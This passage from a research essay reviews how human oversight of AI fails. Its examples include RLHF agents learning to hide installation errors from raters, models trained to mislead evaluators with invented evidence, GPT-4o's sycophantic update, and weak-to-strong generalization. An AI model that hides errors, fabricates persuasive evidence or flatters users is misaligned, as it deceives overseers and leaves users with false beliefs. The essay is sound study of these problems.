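| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

At even odds of success, the best policy is to try the installation and show any errors. RLHF instead trains the agent to hide them, because that policy looks to the rater to be worth 4.5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if the rater overestimates that policy more, on average, than the best policy and also scores it higher. The definition refers only to the rater's errors and scores, so an agent can meet it without intending to deceive.

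When success is unlikely, the best policy is to stop after installing the driver. But the suspicious rater scores a log that shows only the driver at −4.4, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, and to show the failure. This avoids the appearance of hiding something but loses 3.5 points of true value. It is an example of overjustification, in which a policy makes the rater underestimate it less but has a lower true value than the best policy. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

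They prove that if the policy RLHF prefers is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not one that RLHF prefers, then the preferred policy must show at least one of these faults. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.) The reason is simple arithmetic:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If a policy is worth less than another but looks better, the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

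Telling raters to be more suspicious solves only part of the problem. When the chance of success is even, the agent stops hiding errors once the rater's suspicion passes 5/6, because a log with no mention of CUDA then looks worse than a visible failure. But when the chance of success is below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy, which is to stop. Stopping always produces a log with no mention of CUDA. Trying CUDA with the errors hidden produces either that same log or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping.

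### Recovering the true goal

These faults arise partly because ordinary RLHF assumes the rater's score reflects what really happened. Given information about what the rater believed, the learner could sometimes infer the true values from the scores.

Lang and colleagues give an example where the learner can recover the true value of an outcome even though the rater can't tell whether it happened. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. If NumPy installs successfully, the log normally shows nothing, so it looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. Suppose stopping is worth 1, a silent success is worth 6, and the rater is 90% confident that a silent log means success. The rater scores the log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. The learner can calculate the value of stopping from other logs that have only one explanation. If it also has the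 rater's 90% figure, it can solve for the value of a silent success: (5.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 6.

The CUDA example doesn't allow this. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so a learner can infer from the ratings only an average of the values of the two kinds of success. The true value of each is 11. If the rater thinks them equally likely, a goal that values success at 111 with errors discarded and at −89 with errors shown has the same average, so it fits every rating as well as the true values do. A learner that adopted this goal would always discard error messages.

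In general, the learner cannot distinguish two goals if, for every observation, the difference between them averages to zero under the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues write the condition for recovering the true goal as ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}. B turns true values into apparent ones, and ker B is the set of differences that B reduces to zero. Γ adds the rewards of individual moments into a total, and im Γ is the set of totals that can arise this way. The true goal is recoverable, up to a constant, if zero is the only difference in both sets.

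Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A learner given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three versions, though in one of these the ratings did not determine the goal, and they attributed the result to luck. They also proved that when the goal is recoverable, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered goal.

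Nobody could list a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a real computer. Lang and Forré therefore suggest modelling raters as thinking in terms of features, such as "the hand holds the ball". In their model:

true value = sum over features of (how far the feature is present × how much the rater values it)

rating = sum over features of (how far the rater believes it is present × how much the rater values it)

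The value the rater places on each feature is the same in both lines, so a learner given the rater's beliefs can find these values from the ratings and apply them to what really happened. For the robot hand, the learner would treat a high rating for a hand in front of the ball as evidence that the rater values grasping, and then reward real grasps.

This repair has three requirements. First, the developer must know which features the rater thinks in and how strongly the rater believes each is present in each video. Second, these beliefs must vary enough to separate the features' values. If the rater always believes either that the hand has both grasped and lifted the ball or that it has done neither, the ratings give only the combined value of grasping and lifting, and the learner can't infer the value of a grasp without a lift. Third, the learner must be able to detect the features itself.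 A simulator can report whether the hand is really holding the ball, but if the feature is "this proof is correct", detecting it may be the problem the developer wanted human help with.

Lang and Forré relax the first requirement by replacing the exact model of the rater's beliefs with a broader one that "covers" it. The broader model must be able to represent every goal and every pattern of ratings that the exact model allows. They propose building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, in the hope that the rater's features can be translated into these representations. The proposal is theoretical, and they report no experiment testing it on people.

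### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

A rater who sees everything a system does can still mispredict the consequences. Suppose people steer a delivery robot away from a shortcut because they wrongly think it would slip there. A program that learns from their corrections may infer that they prefer long routes.

The error comes from an often unstated assumption in reward learning, where a program infers people's goals from their feedback. The assumption is that the person giving feedback shares the program's model of how actions lead to outcomes. When the person's beliefs differ, the program can explain the feedback only by adjusting its estimate of what the person wants. It therefore records the person's false belief about ice as a preference for long routes. It would then apply the wrong preference on a road that really is dangerous, or for a robot with better tyres.

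Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether people's beliefs about consequences change their feedback. They asked 211 people, mostly undergraduates, to help plan routes for an elf who had to cross a grid of tiles to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Everyone had the same goal. The underlying scoring deducted 1 point for a step and 100 for a fall. On slippery ground, an elf on a tile beside a hole had a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it. The expected loss was about 33 points for each such tile, so a detour was well worth the extra steps. On stable ground, the short route along the edge was best.

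Participants saw maps with either grass or ice. They then read one of two descriptions, assigned at random: the ground was stable and the edges safe, or the ground was slippery and the edges dangerous. After rating how likely Elfie was to slip on a route near the edge, they gave feedback in three games. In one they chose between two routes, in another they dragged points on a route to correct it, and in the third they placed obstacles that forced a new plan from that point on. They never saw Elfie walk, so they could not learn from the results.

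The instructions changed both beliefs and feedback. People who read that the ground was stable rated the edge as 1.3 standard deviations less dangerous on the grass maps, and 0.9 less on the ice maps, than people who read that it was slippery. Each additional standard deviation of perceived danger was associated with a shift in feedback towards routes suited to slippery ground, of 0.45 standard deviations on grass and 0.36 on ice. Multiplied together, these figures put the instructions' effect on feedback through belief at 0.59 standard deviations on grass and 0.33 on ice. The pattern did not differ significantly between the three games, which suggests that asking for corrections instead of comparisons would not solve the problem.

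The instructions also had an effect of 0.48 standard deviations (grass) and 0.66 (ice) that the danger ratings did not explain. This may be because one rating on a five-point scale is a crude measure of belief, or because some participants gave the feedback they thought the instructions called for. Shaheen and colleagues tried to limit the second problem by describing the ground without telling anyone which route to choose. They randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so the link from belief to feedback is less certain than the link from instructions to feedback. The experiment shows that false information about the world can distort all three kinds of feedback, but the researchers did not train a program on that feedback, so how badly a program would go wrong remains a matter of theory.

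Such false beliefs also affect individual overrides. If the ground was stable, every obstacle a worried participant used to block a good short route would count as a wrongful override. Letting people watch the results might correct the belief, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious overseer may never let the agent take the step that would prove it safe.

### Judging by a stand-in

Raters of long texts and complicated programs often have all the information they need but not enough time to check everything. They then rely on signs of quality, such as a confident tone or a program that passes a few simple tests. Training on their ratings can teach the system to produce more of these signs without improving the quality of its work.

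Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small language models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

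After RLHF, the raters approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The blind-spot rate, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, rose in all three set-ups:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
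| Questions, reward model trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rise came with changes in the outputs. After RLHF, wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions, while wrong programs were harder to read and passed the raters' own tests more often. Less effort by the raters does not explain the rise. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterward.

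Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the question-answering results. The reward model never received the passage, so it could not tell whether an argument was true. The model that wrote the answers received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. Training could therefore teach it to write convincing answers but not correct ones. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information was part of a realistic design.

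They then re-ran one of the two question-answering set-ups with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy hardly rose above chance. They did not repeat the human study, so the effect of the repairs on raters' blind spots is unknown. They also did not re-run the programming experiment, where cut-off text affected about a third of the problems.

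The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters, but they still show what can happen when the judge can't check the facts. The reward model saw only the argument, not the passage. Training made the arguments more persuasive, and people who had the passage then accepted more wrong answers. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues deliberately used the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human judgment, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs in much the same way.

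In a more public case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

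According to OpenAI's later account, quoted by the programmer Willison, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards flattery. The ratings were therefore one likely cause among several. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, adds that some testers had found the model slightly "off" before release, but the company went ahead because of good results from A/B tests, in which different users get different versions.

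A larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of which conversations users rate highly. It used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could give users false beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for example when Claude confirmed a user's theory that the authorities were persecuting them.

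The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The harm is called potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards.

Some conversations showed signs that harm had actually occurred. Their ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's judgement or sent a message it had drafted, and many of these users expressed regret. But ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief. Users who believe something false have no reason to give a thumbs-down, so negative feedback is likely to be missing where the AI has misled people most successfully.

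Anthropic notes that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and that they tend to rate conversations they found especially good or bad. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

High ratings for harmful conversations do not automatically produce a harmful model either. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers, choosing the answers this model scored highest did not much change how often they were harmful, so the model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference for harmful answers nor reliably filtered them out.

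### Better raters, more time and fuller views

One objection is that the raters worked under poor conditions, and that skilled people with enough time and a full view would make far fewer mistakes. Of these three conditions, the full view has the best support. In the theory of Lang and colleagues, a rater who sees everything cannot overestimate or underestimate a policy, so deceptive inflation and overjustification both disappear. The repaired experiment by Chandna and colleagues also suggests that a full view helps. With the newer model in both runs, training raised accuracy substantially when the reward model and the answering model had the full passage, and barely at all when they did not. This is only indirect evidence about people, because the judge was a reward model.

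Seeing more of what a system did takes more time and attention, however. A complete log of an agent's work can run to thousands of lines, and a rater who can't read them all must again judge by signs of quality. Lang and colleagues mention the compromise of combining a few slow evaluations based on full information with many quick ones based on partial information.

There is less evidence on whether more time helps. Wen and colleagues took the correct answers to their reading questions from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people can evidently answer such questions given enough time, at least when they are not also shown a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. But nobody in the study judged the same outputs with three minutes and then with thirty. One of the reward models was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers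 still rose by 24 percentage points. According to Chandna and colleagues, those judges had not seen the whole story either, so extra time may not have made up for the missing text.

Skill is the least tested part of the reply. Wen and colleagues did not compare stronger and weaker raters, which they list as a limitation. Greater skill at reading or programming would also do little for someone with a false belief about the world. That person needs the right information, and the experiment with Elfie suggests that providing it can take little effort, since a few lines of text were enough to shift people's feedback. Those lines would do harm if whoever wrote them was mistaken about the ground.

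Developers can also wait before asking for a rating. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. The Claude ratings offer some support for waiting, because users who had acted on the AI's advice and seen the results were more critical than average. But waiting did not make users who had adopted false beliefs more critical. Some of them ended relationships or lost money, and most still expressed no regret.

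## Whether a system can become more reliable than its overseer

Better conditions can make raters more accurate, but no rater is right every time. A system that learns right and wrong only from people might therefore seem unable to avoid their errors. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) formalizes this claim mathematically in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* and argues that neither larger models nor more data can overcome the limit.

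### Supervision as a channel that loses information

The argument treats supervision as a channel that carries information about the truth to the system. An overseer looks at a case and sends a signal, such as a label or a rating, and the system receives only that signal. Some information gets lost because the overseer may click the wrong button, prefer a pleasant style to a correct answer, or reduce a complicated judgement to a single number.

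A theorem called the data-processing inequality then sets a limit:

information about the truth in the trained system ≤ information about the truth in the feedback

More computing cannot recover information that the feedback left out. If a radiologist gives two reports the same rating and only one is correct, the ratings don't show which. Rodriguez Dominguez concludes that a system taught mainly by people has an error floor, meaning that its error rate stays some margin above the lowest achievable rate however large the system gets.

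The inequality is correct, but it applies to all the feedback together, which can contain far more information than any one verdict. Settling a yes-or-no question with even odds takes 1 bit of information. A verdict from someone who is right 70% of the time supplies only about 0.12 bits, yet a few dozen independent verdicts on the same question settle it almost completely. Whether there is a floor therefore depends on the kind of mistakes people make.

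### Where the proof gets its floor

The main theorem rests on three assumptions, plus some technical conditions:

1. Everything the system learns about the truth comes through human feedback.
2. With enough data, training finds a rule that fits the feedback as well as possible.
3. Every rule that best fits the feedback is worse than the rule that best fits the truth, by at least some amount γ above zero.

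In the proof, training ends at a rule that best fits the feedback. Every such rule has an error at least γ above the minimum, so the system's error does too. Because the theorem assumes that γ is above zero, it restates the error floor without explaining why there should be one. The proof uses neither the assumption about the channel nor the data-processing inequality. A separate version does use the inequality, but it also assumes the floor, because it assumes that the feedback carries too little information for the best accuracy.

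The version for RLHF assumes only that people's bias differs between policies, and concludes that the policy they prefer must be worse than the best one. This is wrong. Suppose answer A is worth 2 and answer B is worth 1, and people overrate A by 1 and judge B correctly. Their bias differs between the two answers, but they still prefer A, so a system trained on their ratings gives the best answer.

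The experiments on real preferences are also inconclusive. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers and tested how often they picked the one people preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 40% to 44% of the time when trained on human labels alone, and 44% to 47% with the best mixtures of human labels and another model's scores. A model that is right 40% of the time would be right 60% of the time if its choices were reversed, so the results suggest a fault in the set-up more than a limit on human feedback.

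*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) explains when the best fit to people's labels differs from the best fit to the truth, for systems that sort cases into classes. If people are more likely to give a case its correct label than any particular wrong label, a system that learns the most likely label gets the case right, even if many individual labels are wrong. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls such mistakes class-preserving and proves that, when all mistakes are of this kind, the best rule for the noisy labels is also the best rule for the true ones. The floor on the system's error comes from cases where a wrong label is the most likely one.

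Zhu and colleagues prove that simply training on the noisy labels gives, roughly:

extra error ≤ ε + (1/κ) × √(V/n)

Here n is the number of labelled examples and V measures how complicated the system's rules can be. The signal strength κ measures how clearly people's labels favour the right answer, and ε is the share of cases where the signal is weaker than κ. If raters are right 70% of the time on every yes-or-no case, κ is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 and ε is zero. The extra error then shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, but the same guarantee requires about six times as many labels as it would if every label were correct.

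If instead the usual label is wrong on 4% of scans, up to 4 percentage points of extra error remain no matter how many labels the hospital collects. Without further assumptions, no method that learns only from such labels can guarantee less than 2 percentage points of extra error. The problem is also hard to detect from the labels alone. According to *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023), the best rule cannot be identified in most classification problems unless the learner knows something about how the mistakes arise.

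### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The same principle applies when several people judge one case. The table shows how often a majority is right if each rater is right 70% of the time. In the middle column, the raters' mistakes are independent. In the last column, a fifth of the cases are misleading, and each rater is right on 10% of those and 85% of the rest, which still averages 70%.

| Raters | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared mistakes |
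|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

A system trained on a large panel's verdicts can become far more reliable than any member if the members' mistakes are independent, because independent mistakes are noise that averages out. Mistakes the members share bias the verdicts, however, and the panel's reliability stops improving at 80%.

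Results from real raters look more like the last column. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study in which people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among about five or six of them was right 80.6% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The reference answers came from more careful human raters, so the figures don't count any mistakes that both groups made.

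Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, looked for the source of such mistakes. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first. Error rates varied more between items than between annotators, and the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. That figure is inflated because the measure of ambiguity came partly from the annotators' own disagreements. Chew and colleagues also counted a label as wrong when it differed from the consensus, so an error that all four annotators made would count as correct.

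A model can outperform the people it learned from by, in effect, taking a majority vote of their choices. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always played the move they predicted was most likely. Playing the most likely move lets the better moves of other players outvote one player's blunder. A model that instead picks moves in proportion to how often people play them reproduces the blunders too, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting such a model can't beat the best player it learned from. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to less variety in its data.

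### Students that do not learn their teacher's errors

A system can also outdo a single teacher if it fails to pick up some of the teacher's mistakes. The best-known test, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak AI model in place of a human overseer. The OpenAI researchers trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included, and compared it with an identical model trained on the correct answers. Their measure was:

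gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the same model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when its teacher was a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for keeping to its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF.

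Before seeing their teacher's weak labels, these students had already learned a great deal from text, much of it written by people who knew the right answers. They mainly learned from the labels which of their abilities to use. The theorem's assumption that all information about the truth comes through the overseer therefore didn't hold. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic, since future models would not learn from human text how to do things no human can do.

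The students also learned some of their teachers' errors. When a student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it fitted the weak labels more closely. With unlimited data, plain training should produce a perfect copy of the teacher, as in the experiments described earlier where language models gradually picked up a mistake planted in their teachers.

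Theorists have since proposed several reasons why a student can do better than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training discourages complicated rules, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that the gain in accuracy roughly equals the student's remaining disagreement with the teacher. For one simplified type of network, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates that the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth.

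Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which errors get through. Their student can represent some patterns in the data and not others. It inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest:

teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = A + inherited part

The student beats the teacher if the part of the teacher's error that it filters out is larger than A, the error the student would make even with perfect labels. For example, a model can learn a radiologist's habit of calling "bleed" on images from one old scanner, because the scanner's grain is visible in the images. But it can't learn to repeat the radiologist's occasional misclicks, because nothing in the images predicts them.

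A more accurate teacher therefore doesn't always produce a better student. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The developer can't always tell these situations apart by studying the teachers' labels. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the cases and labels look identical, but the same teacher produces a better student in one and a worse student in the other. To find out which world they are in, the developer needs some correct answers from outside. Li and Cai's theory covers only students that learn linearly and uses squared error, and all their tests use artificial data.

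This filtering may be weak when the overseers are human. Large language models learn from so much human writing that they can probably represent human errors very well. Burns and colleagues expect future models to imitate people more easily than the student models in their experiments imitated weak models.

### Evidence that does not pass through the overseer

The floor can disappear if the system also receives evidence about the truth from a source other than the overseer. Rodriguez Dominguez accepts this and tests it on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. A score based on human supervision picked the right solution 69.6% of the time, and giving equal weight to a second signal raised this to 98.3%. But the second signal was the answer key, so the test doesn't show that a system can improve this way without already having the answers. In a similar test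 on programs, the second signal did not help because the scaling of the two scores cancelled its influence. Independent evidence helps only if it can overrule the human score when the two disagree.

Outside such tests, nobody has a full set of correct answers, and developers rely on evidence that is partly independent of the overseer. A faulty program can crash or return a wrong result even if the reviewer approved it. But someone has to choose the tests, and buggy programs can pass if the tests have gaps. Outcomes can also contradict an overseer. A surgeon may find a bleed that the radiologist and the model both missed, but a hospital gets this evidence only for patients who have surgery, and often too late to help them.

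Proof checkers leave much less for the overseer to judge. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a statement and its proof in a formal notation, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. A person can therefore trust a proof that is too long or too difficult for them to follow. They still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant and check whether the proof relies on extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

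The first of these judgements can go wrong in small ways. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may accept a correct proof of a claim they didn't intend. A statement whose conditions contradict each other is also easy to prove, since no case satisfies them. Checking a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than checking a long proof, so a fallible person can oversee a system that proves theorems they couldn't prove themselves. For most of what AI systems do, such as advising a patient, there is no formal statement to check.

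### AI critics that help the overseer notice errors

Where no independent check exists, developers can train another model to point out problems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques of the code, partly on whether they found the bugs. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings using RLHF.

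In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, CriticGPT found more planted bugs than experienced programmers, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each task. For bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported more nonexistent problems than people did. Contractors working with the critic wrote critiques about as thorough as those it wrote alone, with fewer invented bugs. Raters preferred the team's critiques to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

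McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings from people helped by a critic, so they could not show that this help makes the trained model more reliable. They warned that critics might remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones.

Jain and colleagues tested a different kind of help in their fact-checking study, in which people judged only the sentences the AI was less sure about. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the human majority. The researchers let it judge the sentences it was fairly confident about and gave people the other 280. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall, the combination was right 89.3% of the time, and 91.3% when people could also see the AI's web searches and the quotations it had found. It was therefore more reliable than either people or the AI alone, although the researchers chose the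 confidence threshold using the same sentences, which may slightly inflate the result.

The effect of the help depended on what raters were shown. Quotations and search results raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not detectably lower it on sentences the AI had misjudged. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better still where the AI was right but significantly worse where it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than they were with no help.

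Two AI systems arguing opposite sides may mislead people less than a single AI adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views judged claims about COVID-19. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of sessions with a debate. But in the fact-checking study, showing raters two opposing arguments made no significant difference.

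### When the critic shares the system's errors

A critic's value depends on which errors it misses. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and an overseer working alone finds 500. A critic finds 800, and the overseer confirms all of them. Together they miss 100 errors if the critic's misses are unrelated to the overseer's, but 200 if the critic misses only errors that the overseer also misses.

Now suppose the critic has much the same weaknesses as the system and finds only 400 of the errors. An overseer who kept searching as carefully as before would still reduce the total to 300, if the critic's and overseer's misses were unrelated. But an overseer who assumed that everything the critic didn't flag was correct would leave 600 errors, 100 more than with no critic.

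AI models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is larger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs from 15 models and found that both models in a pair wrongly accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Reading verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their answers lowered this to 9.1%, but only because those verdicts were more accurate, and their errors overlapped at least as much.

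Tests with people suggest that an assistant's errors can spread to the overseer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception by AI and unsafe plans. On questions Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, panels of three people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when they chose from Sonnet's suggested answers. With a different kind of help from Gemini, accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on the questions the models got right. Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect, but the drop was similar for both kinds of help.

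The errors people made without help correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). On 12.7% of questions, people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet and 62.5% for people. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations that used measures of confidence to choose between the human and AI answers, and the results were on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two throughout.

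## Whether the overseer knows when the AI is wrong

In the study by Shi and colleagues, someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the model would have scored about 13 points higher than the model alone. Knowing which one to believe is different from knowing the subject. A radiologist may read scans very well and still not know that the hospital's model does badly on images from one old scanner.

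Suppose the radiologist is right on 80% of scans unaided, the model is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 26% of scans, and the model is right in about 69% of these disagreements. A radiologist who always deferred would match the model's 90%, and one who always picked the right side would reach 98%. But one who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would drop to 85%. To improve on the model, the radiologist has to pick the right side more than 69% of the time.

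Experts often misjudge how much to rely on an AI. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a study by Alex Moehring of Purdue University and collaborators, in which hundreds of professional radiologists read cases with or without an AI tool. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those given the tool did no better on average than those without it. They responded to its predictions but gave them too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also counted the same evidence twice, because they overlooked that the AI was often using the same information they were.

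### Together against the better of the two

Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for it in 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine tasks with different scoring. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

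This average combines losses when the AI was better than the human with gains when the human was better. One plausible reason is that people who are better than the AI can keep their own answer by default and treat the AI as an occasional second opinion, but the same habit hurts performance when the AI is better.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments mostly tested classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories), predate the leading language models, and had widely varying results. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who also did the earlier analysis, have since found a similar pattern for generative AI. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with an AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or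 the AI (an effect size of 0.35).

The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

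Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two working alone sets a demanding standard, partly because researchers identify the better one after seeing the results. A hospital may not know whether its software or its radiologists will do better on next month's scans. But if the software would otherwise run alone, the hospital needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves performance.

### Learning where the AI fails

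An AI's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. An overseer's mental model, or working beliefs about how the AI behaves, includes a guess at where this boundary is. If the guess is wrong, the overseer may accept errors, override correct outputs, or both.

*Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how people learn when an AI is wrong. Online workers inspected objects on a virtual assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin, which labelled each one defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that always gave the correct label but earned them nothing.

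The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin. If Marvin was right 80% of the time, accepting all its answers earned nothing on average, because each right answer gained 4 cents and each wrong one lost 16 (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

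In one game the AI, Marvin, failed only on small circles. One worker learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before working out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes before about the 45th object. Across the experiment, workers earned more when one rule covered all the errors, such as "red squares", than when there were two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features.

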